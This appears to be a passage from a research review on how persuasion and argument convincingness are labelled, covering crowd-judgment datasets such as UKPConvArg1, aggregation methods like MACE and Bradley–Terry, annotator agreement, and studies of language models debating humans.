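People choose which debates to watch, so an audience's votes may partly reflect who turned up. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) instead assigned people texts to read. They gave 637 crowd workers a short questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Participants answered a question such as "Should the death penalty be allowed?" on a slider from no to yes, read a text, and answered again with the text still visible. The text was either a balanced professional summary of both sides or a factual or emotional exchange from an online forum.

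Across 5,185 responses, people who started near either end of the scale moved 0.43 points on average, and everyone else moved 0.51. The balanced summaries produced more change than either kind of forum exchange. No group answered twice without reading anything, so some of the movement may just be people placing the slider slightly differently the second time.

Lukin and colleagues then trained a model to predict whether each reader would move far towards one answer, far towards the other, or not very far. Adding all five personality traits to a model that already had the reader's prior belief raised its F1 score from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones, and from 0.51 to 0.52 for balanced summaries.

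This suggests that a reader's personality affects their response to an emotional argument more than their response to a balanced summary. If so, researchers who label emotional appeals by their outcomes should be especially careful about who the readers were. However, accuracy on the emotional exchanges rose only from 53 to 56 per cent.

### A language model against experienced debaters

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 six-turn debates between the language model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. They named a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality.

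The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on aspects of presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most aspects of substance, such as convincingness, evidence and originality. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so the best current systems can probably do better.

The raters also gave their own stance on the motion before and after the debate. Their stance tended to move towards the side they had named the winner, whether that side was the model or a human. This is some evidence that a rater's judgment of which side was more convincing is correlated with the change in their own stance.

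When a rater names a side the winner and also moves towards it, we can't tell which caused which. The rater might have named that side the winner because it had changed their mind, or moved towards it because they had just decided that it argued better. Since both labels come from one person, a researcher shouldn't count them as independent confirmation that the argument worked.

The side a debater argues also affects the result. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes a test in which two AI systems debated each motion twice, swapping sides the second time. In one set of experiments, the same side won both debates on four of the seven motions. Without the swap, a researcher could easily have credited the winning system with an advantage that came from the motion or the audience.

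### The same text with opposite labels

Two people can read the same debate and vote for different sides without either being mistaken. Voters who report different changes of mind are each answering a question about themselves, whereas annotators who disagree about whether a text contains a threat are trying to answer the same question about the text. A persuasion outcome therefore depends on both the message and the audience. If someone sends the same accident figures to two households and persuades only one, a dataset would contain identical texts labelled "success" and "failure".

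It is difficult to change the listener and keep everything else fixed when the voters are human. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* by using language models as the listeners. They replayed 5,376 Debate.org debates to the models and also ran conversations with simulated users. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. Further training on different political texts could largely remove or reverse this preference, so the same kind of argument did better or worse depending on the listener's training.

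### What an average over an audience leaves out

A researcher could reply that individual differences don't matter much if the audience is well defined. If researchers show a message to a random sample of British adults, for example, the average belief change is a good measure of the message's effect on British adults. They can also use this average to compare two AI systems fairly, as long as both are tested on the same population.

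The votes in debate corpora rarely come from a representative sample. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) modeled individual Debate.org voters, keeping only the 1,131 people who had voted on at least ten of the debates it used. These people cast about 60,000 of the site's roughly 200,000 votes, so an average over Debate.org's votes is weighted heavily towards a small group of regulars.

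Even with a proper sample, very different effects can have the same average. A message that moves 100 people by half a point each has the same average effect as one that moves ten people by five points each and leaves the other 90 where they were. If those ten were frightened or lonely and the message exploited this, the average would not show it.

The average shift also depends on the mix of people in the audience. Suppose message A moves liberals by 2 points and conservatives by 0, while message B moves both by 0.8. If the audience is half liberal and half conservative, A has the larger average effect, at 1.0 points to B's 0.8. If only 30 per cent are liberals, A's average falls to 0.6 and B's is larger.

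Reporting results for each group helps with both problems. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 with help from either a single AI adviser or two AI debaters. Debate improved accuracy over the single adviser by 15.17 per cent among people with mainstream prior beliefs, but by only 4.73 per cent among sceptics. An overall average would describe neither group well. But researchers can only separate groups by traits they have recorded, and estimates for smaller groups are less certain.

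Averaging is harder still when an AI system adapts its messages to each person. If it sends Maria the accident figures and tells her neighbour that everyone else has signed, neither message has reached the whole audience. Researchers can still average the system's results, but they can't use that average as a label for either message.

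## Crowd judgments of which argument is more convincing

Posters who award deltas and audience members who vote are reporting on their own opinions. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, judge arguments on subjects that often don't matter much to them. Researchers can choose which arguments the workers compare and collect several judgments of each pair, which they can't do with deltas. But the resulting labels only record which argument workers found more convincing, so they don't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

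### How Habernal and Gurevych collected comparisons

Much of this research uses UKPConvArg1, a collection of argument pairs that Habernal and Gurevych introduced in 2016 in *Which argument is more convincing?*. They took arguments from two debate websites on 16 questions, such as whether schools should make physical education compulsory. They treated each side of a question as a separate topic, which gave 32 topics, and sampled 25 to 35 arguments of 10 to 110 words from each. Then they paired every argument with every other argument in its topic. A topic with 33 arguments produces 528 pairs, and the whole collection has 16,927.

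Workers couldn't choose the side they agreed with, because both arguments in a pair supported the same side. This is an advantage over votes on Debate.org, where a voter's ideology often predicted the vote. About 66 per cent of workers said they had no view on the topic, 20 per cent agreed with the side they were reading, and 14 per cent disagreed.

Five workers judged each pair. They could choose either argument or say the two were equally convincing, and had to write a short reason. Their instructions were to be objective, to set aside their own position, and not to judge whether a proposition was true.

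The instruction about truth limits what we can learn about manipulation from the labels. In one pair, the first argument was that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 because of a lack of physical activity, and the second was that some children, especially rich ones, don't understand anything except physical education. Four workers preferred the first argument, one of them because it used statistics, and the fifth called the pair equal because neither side cited evidence. Workers who followed the instructions had no reason to check the number of deaths, so an invented figure could have led to the same label as a real one.

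Habernal and Gurevych read 200 of the reasons and found that workers often praised examples, facts and clear logic. A few mentioned morality or tone. (They later sorted such reasons into 17 labels.)

### Estimating which workers to trust

Some crowd workers click at random to earn money faster. Habernal and Gurevych checked the written reasons and rejected 1,161 of about 85,000 judgments, for instance when a worker had pasted the same reason under many pairs. They then used a program called MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) to combine the remaining judgments into a single final label for each pair, known as a gold label.

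Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) describe the model behind MACE in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. They assume that every item has one true label, and that each time a worker answers, they either give that label or "spam", which means picking a label without regard to the item. A worker's competence is the probability that they are not spamming.

The program is given neither the true labels nor the workers' competence. It starts with random estimates of competence and calculates which labels are most probable. Then it uses those labels to improve the estimates, and repeats the two steps 50 times. Workers who often agree with other competent workers end up with high competence scores. The program does this from 100 different starting points and keeps the result that best fits the data.

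Suppose four workers with a competence of 0.8 say that argument A is more convincing than B, and one with a competence of 0.6 says they are equally convincing. If spammers choose evenly among the three answers, a worker with a competence of 0.8 gives the true label with probability 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 0.87, and each wrong label with probability about 0.07. Given all five votes, the probability that "A is more convincing" is the true label is above 99.9 per cent.

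Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on tasks with expert answers. When workers had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, MACE recovered the experts' answer 93 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for a simple majority vote. Convincingness has no expert answer. MACE will give less weight to a worker with sincere but unusual taste, because that worker's votes look much like a spammer's. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns more generally that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels. Discounting unusual reactions is a loss for research on influence, because the people who have them may be the ones a manipulative message works on.

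Habernal and Gurevych kept the 95 per cent of pairs whose labels MACE was most certain about, which left 16,081. They then gave each pair a weight:

w = σ(Σ c(agree) − λ Σ c(disagree)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The first sum is the total competence of the workers who voted for the gold label, and the second is the total competence of those who voted against it. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty λ is 10, so a vote against the label counts ten times as much as a vote for it.

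In the example above, the four matching votes contribute 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and the dissenter subtracts 10 × 0.6 = 6. The total is −2.8, which gives a weight of about 0.06. Without the dissenter, the weight would be 0.96, and with a fifth matching vote of 0.8 it would be 0.98. The weight therefore measures how contested a label is, not the probability that the label is correct, which MACE would estimate at almost 1 in this example.

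### Removing ties and cycles

To rank arguments, researchers need the comparisons to be consistent. If annotators judge A more convincing than B and B more convincing than C, they should also judge A more convincing than C. If they choose C over A instead, the three labels form a cycle and no ranking can match all of them.

Habernal and Gurevych sorted the pairs by weight and added them to a graph one at a time, starting with the least contested. Each pair became an arrow from the more convincing argument to the less convincing one. They skipped the 1,142 pairs that would have completed a cycle and discarded all 3,289 ties, which left 11,650 of the 16,081 pairs.

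Treating tied arguments as equal merged the 33 arguments in an average topic into just 16 groups. It also meant skipping 132 pairs per topic to avoid cycles, compared with 35 when ties were left out. This is unsurprising because a reader may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still notice one between A and C.

They concluded that convincingness behaves like a strict ordering as long as ties aren't allowed. But their procedure would have produced an ordering from any labels, even random ones, because it skips any label that would complete a cycle. They also checked that when a long chain of arrows ran from one argument to another, a direct arrow usually ran the same way. This check couldn't have found a direct arrow running the opposite way, because they would already have skipped it for completing a cycle.

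Better evidence that the labels are consistent is that only 9 per cent of the pairs with a winner had to be skipped because they conflicted with the rest. Adding the pairs in random order raised the number slightly, from about 35 to 42 of the roughly 400 such pairs in each topic. If coin tosses had decided the winners, about half of the pairs added after the early ones had settled the ordering would have conflicted with it. So the crowd's labels do contain a largely consistent ordering, at least for pairs in which the crowd saw a difference. About a fifth of the pairs were ties, and we can't learn anything about those from the ordering.

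Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, ran a similar check at IBM without removing cycles first. Annotators had compared every pair in 892 sets of three arguments, and 96.2 per cent of these sets had no cycle. Random choices would give 75 per cent, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. However, Toledo and colleagues had chosen pairs whose arguments had clearly different scores in an earlier task, which makes cycles less likely.

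Majority labels can also form a cycle without any worker making a mistake. Suppose one worker ranks three arguments A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Deleting one of those labels as noise would discard a real difference in the workers' preferences.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Habernal and Gurevych also scored each argument with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. An argument's score is the share of time a person would spend at it while moving through the graph, usually by following a random arrow from a winning argument to a losing one and occasionally by jumping to a random argument. Since the arrows point to the losing arguments, a high score means that an argument is unconvincing. They represented ties with links in both directions.

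In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (2020), Gienapp, Stein and colleagues point out that a cycle of contradictory comparisons can trap PageRank's random walker and distort the scores. They also object that Habernal and Gurevych had no prior evidence for the strict ordering they used to remove cycles.

Gienapp and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives every argument a positive strength, p, and sets the probability that A beats B as follows:

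P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Researchers choose the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose A beats B in 8 of 12 comparisons, and B beats C in 8 of 12. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two-thirds. The model then predicts that A will beat C 4/(4 + 1) = 80 per cent of the time, even though nobody has compared them. If a worker later compares them and prefers C, the estimated gap between them shrinks a little, so the researchers don't have to delete the judgment.

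An extension of the model can also use ties. It multiplies the opponent's strength by θ, which is larger when workers find it harder to tell arguments apart. With θ = 1.5 and strengths of 2 and 1, the stronger argument wins with probability 2/(2 + 1.5) = 57 per cent. The weaker one wins with probability 1/(1 + 3) = 25 per cent, and the remaining 18 per cent are ties.

Bradley–Terry still puts every argument on a single scale. If two arguments each win half their comparisons, they get the same strength whether all the workers were indifferent or half strongly preferred one argument and half the other.

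Researchers don't need to collect every comparison, because the model can fill in the missing ones. Gienapp and colleagues divided the arguments into groups, arranged the groups in a ring, and compared each argument only with those in its own group and the two neighbouring groups. They tested this on 20 topics from UKPConvArg1, each with 32 arguments. Judging every pair five times takes 2,480 judgments per topic. Scores from 368 judgments had a correlation of 0.92 with scores from the full set, and scores from 176 judgments had a correlation of 0.82. These results only show that a small set of judgments can reproduce the scores from the full set.

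In *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, Simpson and Gurevych (2018) further reduced the number of comparisons needed by using the wording of the arguments. Their method gives similar scores to arguments with similar features, so a judgment about one argument also helps score similar ones. After training on 100 labelled pairs, it picked the more convincing argument 70 per cent of the time, a level two earlier methods hadn't reached after 400 pairs.

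The results also suggest that the elaborate filtering may not be essential for training. The method was right 79 per cent of the time when trained on the filtered labels, and 77 per cent when trained on a single worker's unfiltered judgment per pair, contradictions included. Both versions were tested against the filtered labels, however, so we can't tell how well either would predict the pairs that the filter removed.

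### Asking about a friend's speech

Toledo and colleagues at IBM collected 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words from debate-club members and the public. Annotators saw one argument at a time and said whether they would recommend it, unchanged, to a friend preparing a speech on the same side, regardless of their own opinion on the topic. Each argument's score was the share of annotators who said yes. In a separate task, annotators saw two arguments for the same side and chose the one they thought most people would prefer.

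| Collection | What annotators decided |
|---|---|
| Habernal and Gurevych | Which argument is more convincing, leaving aside truth and their own position |
| Toledo and colleagues, single arguments | Whether a friend should use the argument as it stands in a speech |
| Toledo and colleagues, pairs | Which argument most people would prefer |
| Gienapp and colleagues | Which text has the better logical structure, which has the better style, and which would be more useful in a debate (three separate tasks) |

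These questions can produce different labels for the same text. For example, Maria's neighbour sent her the message "You're the only one holding out." Annotators would probably not recommend it for a speech, because a speaker can't say it to a whole room, but it may work very well on Maria. An annotator asked to guess what most people would prefer might choose it while finding it unconvincing. Annotators who judge arguments for speeches will tend to miss this kind of private pressure, which is a problem when their judgments are used to study one-to-one conversations with AI systems.

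Toledo and colleagues found that the argument with the higher individual score also won the direct comparison in 75 per cent of pairs, and in 84.3 per cent of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. Some of the mismatches are probably noise, and others may come from judging arguments singly instead of side by side, so we can't attribute all of them to the change of question. Gienapp and colleagues kept the format the same and found that scores on their three questions correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.63. Arguments that did well on one question tended to do well on the others, but the rankings were far from identical.

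Annotators agreed much more about pairs of arguments (average kappa 0.42) than about single arguments (0.10). The same annotators agreed well (0.69) on which side a single argument supported, so they were evidently reading the texts. Comparing two arguments is probably easier than judging one with no reference point. But the gap between the kappas exaggerates the advantage of comparing, because Toledo and colleagues had selected pairs with clearly different scores.

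Averaging many answers recovers some reliability. When the annotators of each argument were split into two groups of at least seven, the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.53. When the pairwise task was repeated a few months later with 500 pairs on which most annotators had agreed, the new results had a correlation of 0.81 with the original ones.

In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) extended the speech question to 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, with ten annotators for each argument. Agreement was again low, at 0.12. They calculated two scores from the same answers. One is an average that gives more weight to annotators who usually agree with others. The other is MACE's estimate of the probability that the true answer is yes.

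If seven of ten equally reliable annotators say yes, the weighted average is 0.7. If each has a competence of only 0.3 and spammers choose evenly between yes and no, MACE's probability is about 0.92. In the IBM data, MACE's scores cluster near 0 and 1, while the weighted averages are spread more gradually. A score of 0.95 could therefore mean near-unanimous approval if it is a weighted average, or a fairly ordinary majority if it comes from MACE. The two methods ranked the arguments differently in about 20 per cent of pairs. Gretz and colleagues asked new annotators to compare a sample of these pairs, and the annotators agreed with MACE's ranking only 55 per cent of the time. Neither method is clearly right, so anyone who uses the scores should say which one they chose.

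### Longer arguments usually win

Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, showed that text length can predict which argument people find more convincing, without training a model. Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the longer argument was right 76 per cent of the time on the filtered pairs from UKPConvArg1. The best model Habernal and Gurevych tested on those pairs used about 64,000 text features and was right 78 per cent of the time. In the matched opening replies from ChangeMyView, choosing the longer text was right only 60 per cent of the time.

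The effect of length is much smaller in collections that restrict it. In the IBM pairs, whose arguments differ in length by no more than 20 per cent, annotators preferred the longer argument in 55 per cent of pairs. Gretz and colleagues accepted only arguments of 35 to 210 characters, and length correlated with the arguments' scores at just over 0.2.

As on ChangeMyView, longer arguments may deserve some of this advantage. The workers who judged UKPConvArg1 often said they preferred the argument with more information. Gienapp and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 between length and their three quality scores, but only 0.28 to 0.37 among texts of more than 100 words. They think much of the overall correlation comes from very short texts that deserve their low scores. Even so, a researcher comparing an AI system that writes long responses with one that writes short ones should control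 for length, because otherwise the crowd's preference may mostly reflect which system wrote more.

### Changing the emotion and keeping the meaning

Emotional arguments usually differ from unemotional ones in content too, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of emotion. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, addressed this by rewriting arguments. They collected 250 pairs in English and German from parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and a set of arguments written for research. Each pair contained an emotional and an unemotional argument for the same side.

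They then asked the language model GPT-4o to make the first argument less emotional and the second more emotional, while keeping the meaning of each. Three people rated each of 50 rewrites for similarity to the original. The average was 4.5 out of 5, so the meaning stayed nearly the same. Other ratings confirmed that the rewrites changed how much emotion readers felt.

Five annotators said which argument they themselves found more convincing in each original pair and in each of its three altered versions. Chen and Eger avoided asking them to compare an argument directly with its own rewrite, because the annotators might have answered according to their beliefs about whether emotion should matter.

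When the level of emotion in an argument changed, the annotators' judgments stayed the same in 54 to 62 per cent of cases in every dataset. In the remaining cases, the effect of emotion depended on where the arguments came from. In parliamentary debates, more emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points on average. On the debate portal, it helped and hurt about equally often (18 per cent each). Among the German arguments written for research, which covered subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30 per cent of cases and helped in 14 per cent. Chen and Eger suggest that these subjects call for more factual evidence.

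Emotion may have had an effect even when the judgment didn't change. If A is much better than B, removing the emotion from A could weaken it and still leave it ahead. Annotators also sometimes give different answers for no particular reason, so some of the changes are probably noise. The differences between "helped" and "hurt" are more informative, since random changes should go both ways about equally often. They suggest that researchers can't treat emotional wording as a reliable sign that an argument is convincing or unconvincing.

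The experiment also doesn't distinguish justified emotions from unjustified ones. Stronger language could help a speech that makes listeners fear a danger, whether the danger is real or imaginary, and the crowd label would be the same.

### Does judged convincingness predict belief change?

People who find a message convincing are more likely to agree with it. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. It concluded that such ratings are useful for choosing messages before a campaign.

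That conclusion doesn't follow if the correlation compares people instead of messages. Suppose three people read each of two messages:

| | Ratings out of 10 | Average rating | Belief change in points | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Message B | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

Among the readers of each message, those who gave higher ratings also changed their minds more, and the correlation between rating and change across all six readers is 0.66. But message B produces twice as much change as message A despite its lower average rating, so a campaign that chose by ratings would pick the less persuasive message.

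The same problem affects the link between raters' verdicts and their own changes of stance in the debates between Llama 3.1 and experienced human debaters.

In a 2018 review of 151 message pairs, O'Keefe found that the message people rated as more persuasive was actually more effective in only 58 per cent of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. This discouraging result is probably the most important one for anyone who wants to use crowd judgments as a substitute for measured persuasion.

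It may be somewhat too pessimistic about collections like UKPConvArg1. Two messages often have similar effects, and then chance can decide which one does better in an experiment, so even perfect judges would sometimes appear wrong. Campaign designers also tend to choose between competent drafts, whereas arguments from debate websites range from careful reasoning to near-nonsense. Crowds may be better at predicting the effects of such large differences. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning readers to arguments that already have crowd scores and measuring whether the higher-scoring arguments change beliefs more.

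*Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study in which people rated AI-written messages higher for effectiveness and argument strength than messages from doctors and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If the higher-rated message is the more effective one only slightly more often than chance, these ratings are weak evidence that the AI-written messages would change more minds.

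## Whether effect-based labels are less subjective than tactic checklists

Two crowd workers can both find an argument convincing for different reasons, perhaps one for its evidence and the other for its writing. Experts have scored some of the same arguments on separate standards, so researchers can check which qualities ratings of "convincing" reflect and how much judges agree on those qualities.

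### Fifteen standards for a good argument

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories of argument since Aristotle and combines them into 15 quality dimensions. One is overall quality, and the other 14 belong to logic, rhetoric or dialectic, which deals with settling disagreements through discussion.

| Main dimension | An argument has it if | Narrower dimensions |
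|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it | local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | it persuades the target audience, or strengthens their existing agreement | credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience accepts | global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

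"Local" dimensions concern the premises of a single argument, and "global" dimensions concern what the argument contributes to the discussion. Global sufficiency, for example, requires an argument to rebut the objections its author could have expected.

"You're the only one holding out" would score badly on cogency because it gives Maria no reason to want a crossing, but it could still score well on effectiveness. By definition, an emotional appeal succeeds if it makes the audience more open to the argument, whether or not the emotion is justified, so Maria's guilt would count in the text's favour. A researcher looking for manipulation might therefore start with arguments that score high on effectiveness and low on cogency, although a lie that the raters didn't spot could score high on both.

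Three experts scored 304 arguments from 1 to 3 on every dimension. The arguments came from UKPConvArg1, the collection that crowd workers compared. The experts couldn't observe whether the arguments had persuaded anyone, so their effectiveness scores are predictions. When they rated an argument that people should use plastic water bottles only in emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina, one expert scored its effectiveness low, another medium and the third high.

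Wachsmuth and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It works with any number of raters and can count ratings of 1 and 3 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2.

In a pilot, seven of the researchers rated 20 comments. Alpha was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension, and they then rewrote the guidelines. In the main study, alpha for the two experts who agreed most on each dimension ranged from 0.26 (emotional appeal) to 0.51 (overall quality), with 0.45 for effectiveness and 0.44 for cogency. At least two of the three experts gave the same score to between 87.5 and 98 per cent of the arguments, depending on the dimension, but three people picking scores at random would do so 78 per cent of the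 time.

### Seventeen reasons from crowd workers

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *What makes a convincing argument?*, worked from the bottom up. They took the reasons that crowd workers had written for their choices in UKPConvArg1, split them into about 70,000 short statements, and developed labels by trying to sort samples of them. Another 776 workers then labelled 26,000 of the statements. The resulting collection, UKPConvArg2, has 9,111 argument pairs and uses 17 labels:

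| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Faults of language (losing argument) | abusive; poor grammar, humour or sarcasm; unclear |
| Faults of reasoning (losing argument) | no credible evidence; too little reasoning; irrelevant reasons |
| Barely an argument (losing argument) | only an opinion or rant; nonsense; off topic; generally weak or vague |
| Strengths (winning argument) | more detail, facts or better reasoning; objective or discusses other views; credible or confident; clear; on topic; makes you think; well thought through |

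The most common label by far is for more detail, facts or better reasoning. None of the 17 labels is for deception or an unjustified appeal to emotion. This isn't surprising, since under the original instructions workers were not to judge whether a proposition was true.

Many of the reasons workers gave were about presentation. The argument that 112,000 people had died from a lack of physical activity beat the one about rich children but lost to a better-written argument about fitness and teamwork. One worker said they had stopped reading at the word "cuhz".

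Habernal and Gurevych also removed 3,790 statements that contradicted others, for instance when workers called the same argument on topic in one pair and off topic in another. Some of these contradictions may not have been mistakes, because the workers were comparing arguments, and one that strays slightly from the topic can look focused beside one that strays further.

As a check, the researchers showed new workers each pair with two sets of labels, the real set and one with some labels swapped at random. The workers picked the real set 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that the labels describe the pairs reasonably well, but it doesn't measure how often two people would choose the same labels.

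### Does "convincing" mean sound or effective?

In a follow-up paper, *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (2017), Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues compared the experts' ratings with the crowd's choices. For the 736 pairs in which the experts had rated both arguments, they checked whether the crowd's winner also had the higher average expert rating on each dimension.

Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is based on the share of pairs that two sources put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Convincingness had a tau of 0.64 with overall quality, 0.63 with reasonableness, and 0.59 with both cogency and effectiveness. If there were no ties, 0.59 would mean that the crowd and the experts ordered about 80 per cent of the pairs the same way. The lowest tau was 0.38, for emotional appeal.

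Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that theory and practice largely match, which is fair for overall quality. But the crowd's choices are related equally strongly to soundness and effectiveness, so they don't help a researcher separate sound arguments from merely effective ones.

The experts' ratings of cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, so most arguments that scored well on one scored well on the other. This is partly why it's hard to tell which quality the crowd responded to. If the crowd had cared only about sound reasoning, its choices would still have tracked effectiveness, and if it had cared only about effectiveness, they would still have tracked cogency. Perhaps sound arguments on debate websites usually are the persuasive ones, or perhaps the experts found it hard to imagine a bad argument persuading anyone. To separate the two, researchers would need a collection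 with many arguments that are polished but misleading, or sound but dull.

The follow-up also tested whether ordinary people could do the experts' job by having ten crowd workers rate each of the 304 arguments on all 15 dimensions. Their average ratings agreed with the experts' at an alpha of 0.43 for overall quality, 0.27 for cogency and only 0.13 for effectiveness, the dimension closest to an effect-based label.

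The 0.13 is unreliable, though. Combining the crowd's ratings with MACE instead of averaging them raised agreement with the experts on effectiveness to 0.31 and left agreement on overall quality at 0.43. When Wachsmuth and colleagues split the ten ratings into two groups of five, agreement with the experts on effectiveness was 0.27 for one group's average and −0.06 for the other's.

### Simpler questions in GAQCorpus

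Part of the trouble may have been that 15 scores per argument is a lot to ask of online crowd workers. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) presents a larger collection, GAQCorpus, whose annotators gave only four scores: cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality. It has 5,285 texts from a question-and-answer site, debate forums (including ChangeMyView) and restaurant reviews.

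In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) simplified the annotation task over 14 pilots with linguists. They turned the narrower dimensions of argument quality into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the author is qualified to make the argument. These questions were reminders that annotators didn't have to answer.

To test the new instructions, Ng and colleagues had ten crowd workers rate each of 200 arguments that the original experts had scored. Agreement with those experts on effectiveness was 0.48, compared with 0.13 in the earlier study, and agreement on cogency was 0.46, compared with 0.27. The workers and the sample also differed between the studies, so the new instructions may not explain the whole increase. Still, 0.13 is not a fixed limit on how well people can judge effectiveness.

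The improvement didn't hold for every kind of text. In GAQCorpus, agreement between crowd workers and linguists on effectiveness was 0.52 for the question-and-answer site, 0.32 for restaurant reviews and 0.11 for debate forums. Annotators worked on the debates first, so inexperience may explain some of the lower agreement there.

Irony caused some of the disagreements. One author defended censorship by explaining that their government allowed no freedom of speech, "so I have to argue for this side". Three linguists gave this text 1, 5 and 2 out of 5 for effectiveness. The first had taken it literally, and the second thought the irony made the point well. Annotators using a tactic checklist would have the same difficulty, because they would also need to decide what the author meant.

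### Comparing agreement on tactics and effects

The published figures don't show that annotators agree on effect-based labels more often than on tactics. We might expect higher agreement if effect-based labels were less subjective.

The five students who labeled manipulation in conversations for *SELF-PERCEPT* had an agreement of 0.43, measured by kappa. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of courtroom dialogues, reports a kappa of 0.68 on whether a dialogue was manipulative and 0.59 on who was manipulating. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) reports an average gamma, another agreement measure, of 0.6 for propaganda techniques in news articles. In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), two annotators labeling posts that mix languages had an alpha of 0.76.

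| Type of label | What annotators decided | Agreement | Between whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Whether and how a dialogue is manipulative (*SELF-PERCEPT*) | kappa 0.43 | Five students |
| Tactic | Whether a courtroom dialogue is manipulative (*CLAIM*) | kappa 0.68 | Annotators, on 100 dialogues |
| Tactic | Where an article uses which of 14 techniques (*SemEval-2020 Task 11*) | gamma 0.6 | Each annotator and the final labels |
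| Effect-based | Which of two arguments most people would prefer (Toledo and colleagues) | kappa 0.42 | Crowd workers |
| Effect-based | Whether a friend should use an argument in a speech (Gretz and colleagues) | kappa 0.12 | Crowd workers |
| Effect-based | How effective an argument is (Wachsmuth and colleagues) | alpha 0.45 | The two experts who agreed most |

The kappas are the easiest to compare, since each measures agreement between annotators and corrects for chance. By this measure, annotators agree about manipulation at least as well as about which argument is better, and far better than about a single argument's quality. This comparison is rough, though, because Toledo and colleagues used only pairs with clearly different scores. *CLAIM* tried to keep only dialogues on which most annotators agreed, and if its 100 test dialogues came from that filtered set, 0.68 overstates how well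 annotators agree.

Gamma scores can't be compared directly with kappa scores. Propaganda annotators have to find a passage before they can label it, so they can disagree about where it starts and ends as well as about the technique, and gamma accounts for both. The 0.6 also measures each annotator's agreement with the final labels, which came from the annotators' own work, so each annotator is partly being compared with their own work. The same caution applies to *ProBel* (2026), which reports gammas of about 0.54 for its annotators in Arabic and English.

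*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) uses another measure, an F1 score for how much the passages marked by two annotators overlap. The average score of 0.63 is not corrected for chance and comes from only 46 passages, though the scheme has 20 techniques.

High overall agreement can also hide poor agreement on rare tactics. Most of the labels in the mixed-language posts were for loaded language, name-calling and smears. "Bandwagon", the appeal to what everyone else is doing that Maria's neighbour used, appeared only four times, so we can learn almost nothing from the overall alpha of 0.76 about how reliably annotators recognise it.

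The 0.935 for UKPConvArg1 is the figure most likely to mislead, because it looks like near-perfect agreement but measures a good worker's accuracy against an answer that the worker had helped to decide. In a pilot, Habernal and Gurevych took the worker whom MACE ranked highest for each pair and counted how often that worker's answer matched the estimated gold label. They chose not to report kappa or alpha because other researchers had questioned whether these measures suit crowdsourcing.

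Low agreement between individuals doesn't make their average useless. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable an average of n people's answers is when the answers of any two people have a correlation of r:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

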